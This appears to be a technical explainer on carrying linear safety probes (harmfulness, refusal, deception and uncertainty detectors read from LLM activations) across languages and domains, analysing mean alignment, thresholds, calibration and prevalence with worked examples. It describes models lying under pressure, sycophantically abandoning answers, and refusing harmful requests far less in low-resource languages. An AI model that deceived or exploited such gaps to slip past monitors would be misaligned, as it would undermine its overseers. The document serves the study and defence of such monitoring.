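# When a linear shift can carry safety probes across languages and domains

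## Safety probes and what changes when the language or domain changes

A safety probe is a small classifier that uses a large language model's internal activity to estimate whether a text has some property that matters for safety, such as whether the model is lying, its answer is probably wrong, a request is harmful, or the model will refuse. Probes need little extra computation because they use values the model already computes. They also offer a check on the model's written output, which does not always reflect the processing behind it. Researchers usually train a probe on one language, most often English, or on one kind of text, and then want to use it on another. The training language or domain is called the source, and the new one is called the target.

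### Activations and probe training

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token position has a vector, or list of numbers, called the activation and written h. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. In Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model used in several probe studies, each activation has 8,192 numbers.

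A linear probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight, sums the products and adds a constant:

s = w·h + b

The result s is the score. The weights w define a direction in activation space, and only movement along that direction changes the score.

To find w, a researcher collects examples with and without the property, runs them through the model and stores the activations. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare the two standard methods on a smaller Llama model. The difference of means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones, so w = μ₊ − μ₋. It needs no search, and when the examples come in matched pairs, whatever the two members share cancels out. Logistic regression searches for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, where the probability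 of a positive label is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Both methods also pick up features that merely accompany the property in the training data, so Bajwa and Poesio base their conclusions on test sets that differ from the training set.

Before fitting the logistic regression, they standardise the activations by subtracting the training average and dividing by the training spread, and they use the same training values for all later text. A probe stored in this form therefore includes the average of its source language or domain, which matters when moving it to another.

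The researcher must also choose a layer and a token position. Bajwa and Poesio tried the last token, an average over tokens and a learned weighting of tokens, and found that the best choice depended on the behaviour and the data. The position can also determine what information is available to the probe. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model answers a question correctly. The probes generally separated right answers from wrong ones better at the last token of the answer than at the last token of the question, where the model has not yet produced an answer.

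### Ranking, decision and probability

A probe's score can be used to rank examples, make a yes/no decision, or estimate a probability. Moving to a new language can make the score unreliable for one of these uses without affecting another.

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order. Only the order counts, so adding the same number to every score leaves AUROC unchanged. AUROC suits a reviewer who reads the highest-scoring conversations first and stops when time runs out.

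An automatic filter needs a threshold score above which it flags an example. Bajwa and Poesio avoid accuracy as their main measure because it requires a fixed threshold, and a threshold that works on the training distribution may not work on new data. AUROC does not detect this problem, because a probe can rank every harmful request in a new language above every harmless one and still flag none of the harmful ones.

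A probe's scores must also be well calibrated if they are to be used as probabilities. This means that they match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gaps between the mean score and the observed frequency in each bin. Kyriakou and colleagues trained a probe on French questions, using the model Qwen3 8B, and tested it on other languages. On one question set, its AUROC was 0.82 in both French and Spanish, but its calibration error rose from 0.12 in French to 0.20 in Spanish. Good calibration does not guarantee useful ranking. On the same question set, a baseline that used only the overall rate of correct answers had a calibration error of 0.04 and an AUROC of 0.50.

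### What the labels record

A probe learns whatever its labels record, and labels with similar names can record quite different things.

Each prompt is labeled as harmful or harmless, and each model reply is labeled by whether it is a refusal. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, take the harmfulness labels from a benchmark of harmful and harmless requests, which they extended to 23 languages. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes the most accurate way to label refusal, which is to generate a full reply and check it. It also describes a proxy that takes less compute, based on the probability that the reply opens with a typical refusal word. Aziz and colleagues used another language model to check the replies, and it agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of 600 examples. Averaged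 over three models, refusal of harmful prompts fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages, those with plenty of text on the web, to 43.9% in low-resource ones, although the harmfulness labels were the same across languages.

Uncertainty probes, such as those of Kyriakou and colleagues, are trained on whether the model's own answers were right. Here too, a second model marked the answers, and its marks matched the human labels on 90.3% of items. Agreement was weakest in Japanese, where almost all the errors were correct answers marked wrong. So part of an apparent change between languages can come from the labelling.

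Translating a dataset leaves only some of its labels valid. A harmful request normally stays harmful in translation, so its label can be reused. Refusal and correctness depend on what the model does in the new language, so they need new labels.

Honesty is the hardest case, because three different labels go by that name. Some datasets label whether a statement written by a person or another model is true. Others label whether the model's own answer was wrong, and a third kind labels whether the model lied. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. Their working definition of a belief is the answer the model gives consistently when nothing in the prompt pushes it to deceive. They ask the same question several times in neutral terms and compare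 the result with what the model states under pressure.

Suppose a model consistently names Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked neutrally, but names Sydney in a sales brochure whose author would profit from the error. The model is lying in the brochure, and its underlying belief is accurate. If it names Sydney in both settings, it is wrong but not lying. If it believes the capital is Sydney and writes Canberra to mislead, it is lying even though the sentence is true. If a user types that Sydney is the capital, the text contains a false statement, but the model has asserted nothing.

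Training sets for deception probes often use another stand-in, the instruction given to the model. Bajwa and Poesio, following an earlier design, place the same unfinished true fact after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be deceptive, and label the example by the instruction. These substitutions measurably weaken transfer. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built a set in which the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user. Probes for ordinary factual truth scored an AUROC of about 0.55 on it, close to guessing. A probe may fail in a new domain because the labels there mean something different, and no adjustment of the activations will fix that mismatch.

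### The additive picture

The hope that a simple shift can carry a probe across languages rests on a picture in which an activation is a sum of two parts:

h ≈ m + c

Here m depends only on the language or domain, and c only on the content. If this held exactly, the activations for a sentence and its translation would differ by the same vector regardless of content, and adding that vector to every target activation (mean alignment) would undo the change.

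The idea developed in 2019 and 2020 in work on multilingual BERT, a model that Google trained to fill in missing words in Wikipedia text from 104 languages. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) used 5,000 pairs of translated sentences to compute the average vector from an English sentence to its German translation. They added this vector to each English sentence's vector and looked for the nearest German sentence. It was the correct translation more than half the time in all but the bottom layers. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2019) wrote in *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* that language identity "can be approximated as a constant shift in the representation space".

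The same three researchers tested the idea more fully in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020). They averaged the representations of many sentences in each language and subtracted that average from the representation of every sentence in the language, a step called centring. They reasoned that function words and other frequent features of a language dominate its average, while meaning varies from sentence to sentence and largely averages out. Centring raised the accuracy of finding a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates from 0.776 to 0.838. A linear map fitted on a small set of translated sentences reached 0.983, so much of the difference between languages was regular but not a constant shift. After centring, a classifier could still identify a sentence's language 85% of the time, down from 96%. Centring also requires knowing which language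 the text is in.

Other results from 2020 are mixed. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Looking for Clues of Language in Multilingual BERT to Improve Cross-lingual Generalization*, replaced the English average inside the model with that of another language, and the model began to output words in that language. In one German retrieval test, however, centring each language at zero lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 59.6%, while moving one language's average onto the other's raised it to 65.8%. Both operations align the averages, but the results differed because the test compared vectors by angle, which depends on where zero lies. Gonen, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *It's not Greek to mBERT*, found that language identity occupied a subspace of several directions. When they tried to translate single words by exchanging the language part, the correct word came first 10.5% of the time, against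 3.6% for a baseline that exchanged nothing. Asking the model for the translation in a fill-in-the-blank sentence succeeded 44.9% of the time, and they concluded that the model stores most of this translation information non-linearly.

These results are old and involved no safety labels, but they show that an average captures part of what distinguishes languages in one early model. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) later studied a related model, XLM-R, and found that the regions occupied by 88 languages were similar once each language's average was removed, particularly in middle layers. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2026) still splits activations into a language part and a content part in newer models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, though it fits the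 split with a method that removes all linear traces of language. In Llama 3.1, this mixed together sentences from the 12 languages used for fitting, but sentences from six other languages remained partly clustered by language.

The case for a linear shift is weaker across domains than across languages. Translation keeps the content the same, so the average difference between parallel texts is mostly about language. Insider-trading scenarios and trivia questions have no parallel versions, so the difference between their averages mixes style with subject matter.

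### Five differences between source and target

A small example shows what can go wrong. Each activation has two numbers, and the probe's score is the first number, with a threshold at zero. In the source, two harmful prompts lie at (3, 0) and (1, 0), and two harmless ones at (−1, 0) and (−3, 0). The probe ranks and classifies all four correctly.

If a **constant offset** moves every target activation by (−2, 0), the harmful prompts score 1 and −1 and the harmless ones score −3 and −5. The ranking is still perfect, but the probe misses the harmful prompt that scores −1. Aziz and colleagues found a similar pattern. Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, but AUROC stayed above 0.85 in most of the languages they tested.

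If a change of scale halves every number, the ranking and the decisions stay the same, but the probability for the first harmful prompt drops from 0.95 to 0.82. Shrinking the numbers around a point other than zero would also move scores across the threshold, and shrinking coordinates by different amounts can change the ranking. In *Inducing Language-Agnostic Multilingual Representations*, Zhao, Eger and colleagues (2020) normalised both averages and variances, and gained 1.9 points with multilingual BERT and 2.5 with XLM-R on a test of logical inference across languages. Their figures do not separate the effect of changing the scale from that of changing the averages.

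A change of language or domain can also turn the direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. If the harmful prompts lie at (0, 3) and (0, 1) and the harmless ones at (0, −1) and (0, −3), a probe that reads only the first number scores them all zero, although a probe on the second number would separate them perfectly. If the direction makes a half turn, the original probe ranks the harmless prompts above the harmful ones. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports such a reversal within one language. Probes trained on simple factual statements in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 on negated versions of those statements. In middle layers the same kind of probe worked on both, so whether this problem arises can depend on the layer.

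**A weaker signal** can limit every linear probe. For example, if the harmful prompts lie at (2, 0) and (−0.5, 0) and the harmless ones at (0.5, 0) and (−2, 0), no linear probe can achieve an AUROC above 0.75. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) tested an English harmfulness probe against harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The probe lost less than 0.04 AUROC in high-resource languages and between 0.20 and 0.42 in low-resource ones. A weaker signal could explain the larger losses, but so could a rotation of the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts.

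**A different prevalence.** Prevalence is the share of positive examples. If the target has the same two harmful prompts but eighteen harmless ones, nine at each of the old positions, AUROC is still 1 and no prompt has moved, but the average activation changes from (0, 0) to (−1.6, 0). Anyone comparing only the averages would mistake this for an offset. Such changes are common with uncertainty probes, because models answer more questions correctly in some languages than in others. On one question set in the study by Kyriakou and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38% of questions correctly in English and 14% in Japanese. They suspect that two of these problems affected their results, with ranking getting worse as languages grew more distant from the source and calibration getting worse as the share of correct answers changed.

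## What subtracting a mean does to a probe's scores

Mean alignment adds one vector to every target activation: the source average minus the target average. Write t for that vector. If the probe's weights and constant stay as they were, the new score of a text is

w·(h + t) + b = (w·h + b) + w·t

The term w·t does not depend on h, so it adds the same number to the score of every text in the target. The probe reduces t to that one number, however many entries t has.

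### One constant for every score

Subtracting the same vector from every target activation shifts all of a linear probe's scores by the same amount. This cannot change AUROC within the target, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A correct estimate of the offset, a badly wrong one and a random vector all give the same AUROC.

Mean alignment can change which texts a filter flags, but only as a new threshold would. A filter that flags a text when s + w·t exceeds a threshold τ flags exactly the texts for which s exceeds τ − w·t. The constant w·t equals the average source score minus the average target score, so anyone who has the scores can compute it without the activations. The same is true of probes that standardise their input, because replacing the stored source average with the target average, while keeping the stored spread, is mean alignment.

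The shift also changes the probe's probabilities. In logistic regression, the odds of a positive label are eˢ, where s is the text's score, so adding the same amount to every score multiplies every text's odds by the same factor. This can correct probabilities that are consistently too low, but it can't correct scores that are too spread out or too close together.

Mean alignment therefore will not fix a probe that ranks target examples badly. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes on textbook-style text to recognise correct medical answers. The probes lost 0.095 AUROC on average when the same facts appeared in the style of a patient, a clinical note or an internet post, and 0.21 on a different set of exam questions. Subtracting a constant vector could not have recovered any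 of this lost AUROC.

A probe can rank examples well in a new language and still need a different threshold there. *Towards Multilingual End-of-Turn Detection using Frozen Speech Encoders* (2026), which studies classifiers that decide from audio whether a speaker has finished, distinguishes a threshold chosen on the language under test to keep false alarms at 5% from one carried over from another language. It notes that AUROC is the same either way. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) reports this in language models. Probes trained on English to predict whether a model would solve a problem still ranked many problems correctly in other languages, but the same score corresponded to different success rates across languages.

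AUROC is also insensitive to prevalence, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), a study of probes for faulty tool calls, recommends it for comparing models with different error rates. For the same reason, AUROC can't be used to tell whether an offset or a change in prevalence has moved the target average.

### When the ranking does change

The argument above requires one vector, one target and a fixed linear probe. If the reported AUROC rises after mean alignment, at least one of these conditions did not hold.

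The most common case is a score pooled over several languages. A reviewer who reads a single queue of conversations in English, Hausa and Korean needs a ranking across all three, and mean alignment adds a different constant to each. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, split a pooled AUROC into comparisons within a group and comparisons between groups. With languages as the groups,

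pooled AUROC = Σ P(g | positive) · P(g′ | negative) · A(g, g′)

where the sum runs over all pairs of languages and A(g, g′) is the chance that a random positive in language g outscores a random negative in language g′. Mean alignment leaves the terms with g = g′ alone and changes the others.

Suppose a probe ranks perfectly within each of two languages that have equally many examples, half of them positive, but an offset places every score in one language above every score in the other. The positives in the lower-scoring language then score below the negatives in the higher-scoring one, and the pooled AUROC is 0.75. Aligning the means raises it to 1 if the scores have the same distribution in both languages apart from the offset. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives a general formula, which puts the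 pooled AUROC for ten such languages at 0.55.

Movahhedrad and colleagues also looked for the effect in real data, using 35 uncertainty methods to score 11,019 answers by the model Stable LM 2 12B to questions from four tasks. In 66 comparisons on held-out data, one method beat another within every task but lost under some mixture of the tasks. Adjusting each method's scores to have the same distribution in every task, which is a stronger correction than matching averages, removed all 66 reversals. They warn that such alignment can discard useful information about the groups. If a model is wrong more often on one task, its average error score should be higher there, and removing that difference makes the pooled ranking worse.

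A high pooled AUROC can also mislead. In a deception-monitoring example from *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), the AUROC of a score based on a Qwen model's confidence rose from 0.732 to 0.793 when the data included prompts that asked for falsehoods. The higher AUROC partly reflected which prompt the model had received.

Retraining the probe is another exception. With a single source language, centring the data before training moves all the training points together, and ordinary logistic regression finds the same weights with a different constant. With several languages, each centred on its own average, the points move relative to one another and the weights change. *What Do Multilingual Self-Supervised Speech Encoders Know About Sentence Meaning?* (2026) uses this kind of centring, before both training and testing, to see how far a probe depends on directions specific to a language or speaker.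 (If language and label are correlated in the training pool, centring can also remove part of the signal, a danger that belongs to a later section.)

Even with retraining, much of the gain can be a change of threshold. In *Adapting Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Dysarthria Detection in Parkinson's Disease*, Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to recognise the disease from recordings of people repeating "pa-ta-ka" in Czech, German or Spanish. For each target language, they had patients and healthy speakers in the other two languages but only healthy speakers in the target. Before training, they shifted the source recordings so that the average for healthy speakers matched the target's. On Czech, with the speech model HuBERT, the share of patients detected rose from 0.35 to 0.93, while the share of healthy speakers correctly cleared fell from 0.98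 to 0.43. F1, which ignores correctly cleared speakers, rose from 0.48 to 0.74. Yet across all nine combinations of language and speech model, the average of the two shares was 0.64 before the shift and 0.63 after it. The classifiers missed fewer patients but raised more false alarms, as they would have with a lower threshold.

Probes with more than two classes are a third exception, because each class has its own weights, so a shift can change each class's score by a different amount. For example, a probe might sort replies into refusal, compliance and a request for clarification. If one prompt has the class scores (1, 0, −5) and another has (1, −5, 0.5), their refusal probabilities are 0.73 and 0.62. If a shift adds 2 to the compliance score and nothing to the others, the probabilities become 0.27 and 0.62, and the order reverses. A shift can reorder examples for a nonlinear probe even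 with two classes, because it may switch on a hidden unit for some texts and not for others. It can also reorder them for a probe that compares activations by angle. Averaging a linear probe's scores over tokens, or taking the highest, preserves the order as long as every token gets the same vector.

Finally, the vector can be applied inside the model, at a layer before the one the probe reads. The layers in between are nonlinear, so they may turn the same vector into a different change for each text, as in an experiment discussed later alongside rotations.

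### Offset and prevalence in one average

For a fixed probe within one target, only the value of the constant w·t matters, and whether that value is right depends on what the difference between the two averages contains.

Let μ₋ be the average activation of the source negatives and Δ the vector from there to the average of the positives. If a share π_S of the source examples are positive, the source average is

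μ_S = μ₋ + π_S Δ

Now let the change of language displace every activation by the same vector δ, the offset, and let the target have its own prevalence π_T. Its average is

μ_T = μ₋ + δ + π_T Δ

and subtracting the first from the second gives

μ_T − μ_S = δ + (π_T − π_S)Δ

Mean alignment removes the whole right-hand side, although only δ is an error. The second term arises because the source and target contain different proportions of positives. Removing it shifts every score by (π_S − π_T) w·Δ, where w·Δ is the gap between the average scores of positives and negatives. The scores end up too high if positives are rarer in the target than in the source, and too low if they are more common.

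The second term is zero in directions orthogonal to Δ, so the averages give the correct offset there. But any probe with a useful source score must have some component along Δ. A difference-of-means probe has w = Δ, so it measures only the direction in which prevalence and offset are mixed.

Without labels, average scores cannot distinguish a shift in the scores from a change in prevalence. If the average target score is 1.8 below the source average, all the target scores may have shifted down by 1.8 with no change in prevalence, or there may be no shift and the target may contain a smaller share of positives. More unlabelled text would make the 1.8 figure more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

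The full distribution of scores holds more information than its mean, but using that extra information requires assumptions about what has stayed the same. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves a general version of this. If two ways of labelling the target both fit the labelled source data and the unlabelled target inputs, no method can tell which is true, and some classifiers' accuracy depends on which one is. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) shows what assumption has to be added in one family of models. It restricts the form that the change in the inputs may take, then recovers both that change and the class shares.

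### A target with 5% positives

In a hypothetical example, a probe's source scores are normally distributed around +2 for positives and −2 for negatives, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The source classes are balanced. With a threshold of 0, the probe catches 97.7% of positives and wrongly flags 2.3% of negatives. In the target language, every score is 3 lower and only 5% of texts are positive.

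The positives now centre on −1 and the negatives on −5. Recall, the share of positives that the probe flags, falls to 16%. The average target score is 0.05 × (−1) + 0.95 × (−5) = −4.8 and the average source score is 0, so mean alignment adds 4.8. By the formula, 3 of this corrects the offset and the other 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 comes from the difference in prevalence. After alignment, the positives centre on 3.8 and the negatives on −0.2, which is so close to the threshold that the probe flags 42% of the negatives.

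| Target | Added to each score | Recall | Negatives flagged | True and false alarms in 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced by −3, uncorrected | 0 | 16% | almost none | 79 and 0 |
| Displaced by −3, mean alignment | 4.8 | over 99.9% | 42% | 500 and 3,997 |
| Displaced by −3, right correction | 3 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 489 and 216 |
| Not displaced, uncorrected | 0 | 97.7% | 2.3% | 489 and 216 |
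| Not displaced, mean alignment | 1.8 | over 99.9% | 42% | 500 and 3,997 |

AUROC is 0.998 in all five rows. In the last two, the change of language causes no offset, so the probe already works without correction. Mean alignment still adds 1.8 to the scores and produces the same 42% false-alarm rate as before. Its result does not depend on the true offset, because it always moves the average target text to where the average source text was. With balanced training data and a threshold halfway between the classes, that point is the threshold. If nearly all target texts are negative, nearly half of them will end up above it.

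The size of the error depends on the difference in prevalence between source and target. With 30% positives in the target, mean alignment would flag 12% of negatives. With 80% positives, it would instead miss more positives, lowering recall to 79%.

Aligning the means also worsens a pooled ranking. If the reviewer merges the undisplaced target with an equally large source set, AUROC over the combined texts is 0.998. Aligning the means before merging lowers it to about 0.96, because ordinary target texts then score higher than some source positives.

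The same problem arises with EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. *SPDIM* (Li, Kawanabe and Kobler, 2024) analyses a standard method that recentres each person's recordings before a shared classifier labels them. The method averages covariance matrices in a curved space, so it is related to mean alignment but not identical to it. The paper shows that the recentred features still depend on the share of each class in that person's data. In sleep staging, the same stage of sleep would get different features in someone who spent half the night in it and someone who spent a tenth.

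On data from 426 sleepers, recentring each person separately gave an accuracy 4.8 points below that of the study's own method, averaged over the sleep stages. Using one average for everybody reduced the gap to 3.7 points. Adjusting only the classifier's constant terms after the recentring reduced it to 3.0 points, so a change of threshold undid part of the harm. In the study's main comparison, recentring helped healthy sleepers (70.1% against 68.3%) but hurt patients (64.9% against 66.3%). *Rectifying Geometric Misalignment* (2026) describes the failure as catastrophic when recordings arrive as a stream and the class shares change over time.

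Aligning more of the distribution has the same problem. If a correction made the target scores follow the source distribution exactly, the probe in the example would flag half the target texts, and at least 45% of all target texts would be false alarms. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general bound of this kind. When the class shares differ more between source and target than the aligned features do, the sum of the classifier's error rates on source and target cannot fall below a certain minimum, which rises as the alignment improves.

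### Ways to estimate the offset

A correct shift requires an estimate of δ that does not depend on prevalence. For a fixed linear probe, it is enough to know the single number w·δ, which can be estimated from a modest amount of data.

**Parallel texts.** This method runs the source texts and their translations through the model and averages the differences between the members of each pair. Both members have the same label, so differences in prevalence cancel out. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes such data, which a model produced by translating questions and answers from English into French, Bangla and Amharic. Every question-answer pair kept its original hallucination label. Mishra and colleagues built an equivalent for writing styles. They had a model rewrite 500 medical questions in four styles and paired each question with a right and a wrong answer, so exactly half of the texts in every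 style are positive.

The method therefore works only for labels that translation doesn't change, such as harmfulness. It also assumes that translated text produces activations in the same place as text written in the language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, translated harmful prompts into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then had native speakers correct the translations and rewrite them to suit the local culture. In the middle layer they give figures for, the literal and localised versions differed along the English harmful-minus-safe direction by at most about 3% of the English gap between harmful and safe prompts. This gives the assumption some support, but the localised prompts were still rewrites of translations, and requests that began in those languages might differ more.

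If we average only texts known to be harmless, or known to be honest, in each language, the difference between the two averages is δ, however common positives are in the rest of the data. Hernandez and colleagues used healthy speakers this way. These known negatives must be of the same kind in both languages, because comparing English recipes with Swahili news would also measure the difference in topic. The method assumes that changing the language shifts positives by the same vector, which can't be checked with negatives alone.

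That assumption can fail. *Language Orthogonalization of Self-Supervised Speech Representations for Cross-lingual Parkinson's Disease Detection* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found that the same shift brought healthy speakers of different languages closer together but did much less for patients. A classifier's F1 score for telling the three languages apart (chance is 0.33) fell from 0.99 to 0.76 on healthy speakers but only from 0.98 to 0.94 on patients. Kim and colleagues point out that a constant shift does not change the spread or correlations within each language. After the shift, thresholds chosen on the training languages still missed more patients than intended.

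Oppong and colleagues subtracted the average safe prompt in each language, then measured how far harmful prompts moved from that average along the English direction. For most pairs of model and language, they moved less than 10% as far as in English. In those cases, correcting the offset would put the safe prompts in the right place but leave the average harmful prompt close to them. Swahili in a Llama model was the exception, at 27%. The uncorrected projections of its harmful prompts were negative, so the offset had hidden a partly intact difference between the classes.

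Known negatives could also provide a simple correction for rare behaviours. If almost all target traffic is harmless, its average should match that of the source negatives rather than that of the balanced training set. In the worked example, this means adding 2.8 instead of the correct 3. The probe then has 96% recall and flags 1.4% of negatives.

**A balanced labelled sample.** With labels for some target texts, one can average the scores of each class and take the midpoint of the two averages. If the gap between the classes has not changed, the distance from the source midpoint to this one is the offset along the probe. If the gap has changed, the midpoint is still a sensible threshold, and Mishra and colleagues put the boundary of their difference-of-means probe there. With scores spread as in the example, 20 texts of each class give the midpoint with a standard error of 0.16. Forty texts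 drawn at random would contain about two positives, so building the sample requires a search for positives, and those found may be easier to classify than those missed.

One way to estimate the shift between two languages is to average the model's activations on neutral text in each, such as encyclopedia articles or news, and take the difference. *SHIFT* (2026) uses this kind of centring as one of its baselines for multilingual search. The method needs no labels, and the share of harmful requests in the target data doesn't affect the estimate. It assumes that a language shifts activations on general text by the same vector as activations on the prompts or replies the probe will read, at the same token position. Both averages must come from neutral text, because comparing neutral Swahili text with English training prompts would mix the effect of language with that of format. The method is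 of little use between domains, since no text is neutral between trivia questions and insider trading.

### Estimating prevalence from flagged texts

Someone who knows the target prevalence can also use the formula to find the offset, by reweighting the source classes to match that prevalence and then taking the difference between the source and target means. In the example, a source set with 5% positives would average −1.8, which is 3 above the target's −4.8.

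*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a well-known method for estimating prevalence without target labels. Its introductory example is a pneumonia classifier that flags 0.1% of patients for months and then 5% in January. The method assumes label shift, meaning that the class shares change while the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. In the example, more people have pneumonia in January, but the disease looks the same as before. The procedure for a probe with two classes is as follows.

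1. On labelled source data that played no part in training, measure the share of positives flagged, r, and the share of negatives flagged, f.
2. Carry both rates over to the target. The probe's output depends on the label only through the input, so if the inputs within each class have the same distribution, the rates are the same too.
3. Run the probe on unlabelled target texts and record the share flagged, m.
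4. The flagged texts are a mixture of true and false alarms, so m = π_T r + (1 − π_T) f. Solve for prevalence: π_T = (m − f)/(r − f).

With more than two classes, a table of error rates, the confusion matrix C, replaces r and f. The last step becomes q = C⁻¹q̃, where q̃ lists the shares of predicted classes and q lists the estimated true shares. The source must contain every class found in the target, and C must have an inverse, which for two classes means that r and f must differ.

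The estimate can still work if the probe is biased or badly calibrated, but a weak probe makes it unstable. If r is 0.6 and f is 0.4, an error of one percentage point in m becomes an error of five points in the prevalence. *Graph–Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (Kimura, 2025) raises the same concern about error rates measured on a few hundred examples. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) studies an alternative that uses the full probabilities instead of yes/no flags. The alternative's mean squared error was two to ten times lower in the paper's experiments, but the paper's guarantee for it requires well-calibrated probabilities on the source.

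When the example has no displacement, the method works. The probe flags 7.0% of the target, and (0.070 − 0.023)/(0.977 − 0.023) gives a prevalence of 5%. An offset breaks step 2 because it changes r and f. With a displacement of −3, the probe flags 0.8% of texts and the estimate is −1.6%, which is impossible. With a displacement of +1, the estimate is 19%, which is wrong but plausible. Aligning the means first does not help. The probe then flags 45% of the target, and the estimated prevalence is also 45%, close to the 50% that mean alignment assumes.

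Zhang, Schölkopf and colleagues (2013), in *Domain Adaptation Under Target and Conditional Shift*, treat cases where both the class shares and the distributions within classes change. One version of their assumption, restated in *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023), allows each class its own linear map and offset. The simplest case is the same offset for every class. Tachet des Combes and colleagues require only that the classes match after some transformation of the features, and they reweight the source to the target's estimated class shares before comparing the two.

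We can apply the same idea to the example by alternating between estimating the prevalence and estimating the correction. With the initial correction of 2.8, the flagged share gives a prevalence of 4.1%. Reweighting the source to 4.1% positives changes the correction to 2.96, which gives a prevalence of 4.8%, and further rounds approach the true values of 3 and 5%. This works because each class's score distribution has kept its shape and the gap between the classes has not changed. If the negatives still move by −3 but the gap halves, the procedure converges to the right correction but a prevalence of 2.5%, half the true figure.

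## Telling a displaced signal from a weakened one: harmfulness and refusal probes

When a harmfulness probe misses harmful requests in a new language, its scores may only have shifted, or the model may separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly in that language. Both problems can produce the same number of missed requests, and researchers disagree about which one causes models' unsafe answers in low-resource languages. Four measurements on labelled text in the new language can usually distinguish the two.

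### Four measurements on the target

1. The source probe's AUROC on the target, compared with its AUROC on held-out source text. An offset cannot change this number, so a fall means that the ranking has got worse.
2. The source probe's accuracy on the target at its old threshold. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives flagged and the share of negatives passed, is the better version because it does not depend on prevalence.
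3. Its accuracy at a threshold chosen on a few labelled target examples and measured on others. The gain over the second measurement is what a shift can repair, since a new threshold does the same work as mean alignment.
4. The AUROC of a target-trained probe that reads the same layer and token position. This estimates how much signal a linear probe could find there.

| Source probe's AUROC on target | Accuracy at old threshold | Accuracy at reset threshold | Target-trained AUROC | Likely cause | Repair |
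|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | About the same | High | The probe has carried over | None |
| High | Low | High | High | Displaced scores | Reset the threshold or shift the mean |
| Near 0.5 | Low | Low | High | A turned direction, or labels that mean something else | Check the labels, then retrain on the target or try covariance or rotation alignment |
| Well below 0.5 | Low | Low | High | A reversed direction, or swapped labels | Check the labels, then try another layer or retrain |
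| Low | Low | Low | Low | A signal too weak for any linear probe | Try another layer, token position or kind of detector |
| Reduced | Low | Better, but below source accuracy | Equally reduced | Displaced and weakened scores | Reset the threshold and expect more errors than in the source |

The first measurement limits how high the third can be. If the scores in each class are normally distributed with the same spread, and the class means are d standard deviations apart, then AUROC is Φ(d/√2) and the best possible balanced accuracy is Φ(d/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.98 allows a balanced accuracy of about 93%, 0.85 allows about 77%, and 0.56 allows about 54%. Even at its best threshold, a probe with an AUROC of 0.85 misclassifies nearly a quarter of a balanced sample, although that AUROC can suggest successful transfer.

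The third measurement needs few labels when the classes are far apart. A threshold placed midway between one positive and one negative example has a standard error of 0.71 standard deviations, which falls to 0.5 with two examples of each class and 0.13 with 32 of each. A threshold that is off by 0.71 still classifies 90% of the class it moved toward correctly when the classes are four standard deviations apart, but only about half of that class when the AUROC is 0.85.

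The fourth measurement takes the most work and is the easiest to get wrong. An activation has thousands of numbers, so a regression can separate fifty labelled examples perfectly and then do badly on new text. A low result may therefore mean too few labels, and a fair comparison is a source-language probe trained on the same number of examples. A high result can come from a shortcut in the data. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied models that read images as well as text. On one set of requests about photographs, a probe had an AUROC of 0.96 even when a blank grey image replaced the photograph, because the wording alone was enough to predict the label.

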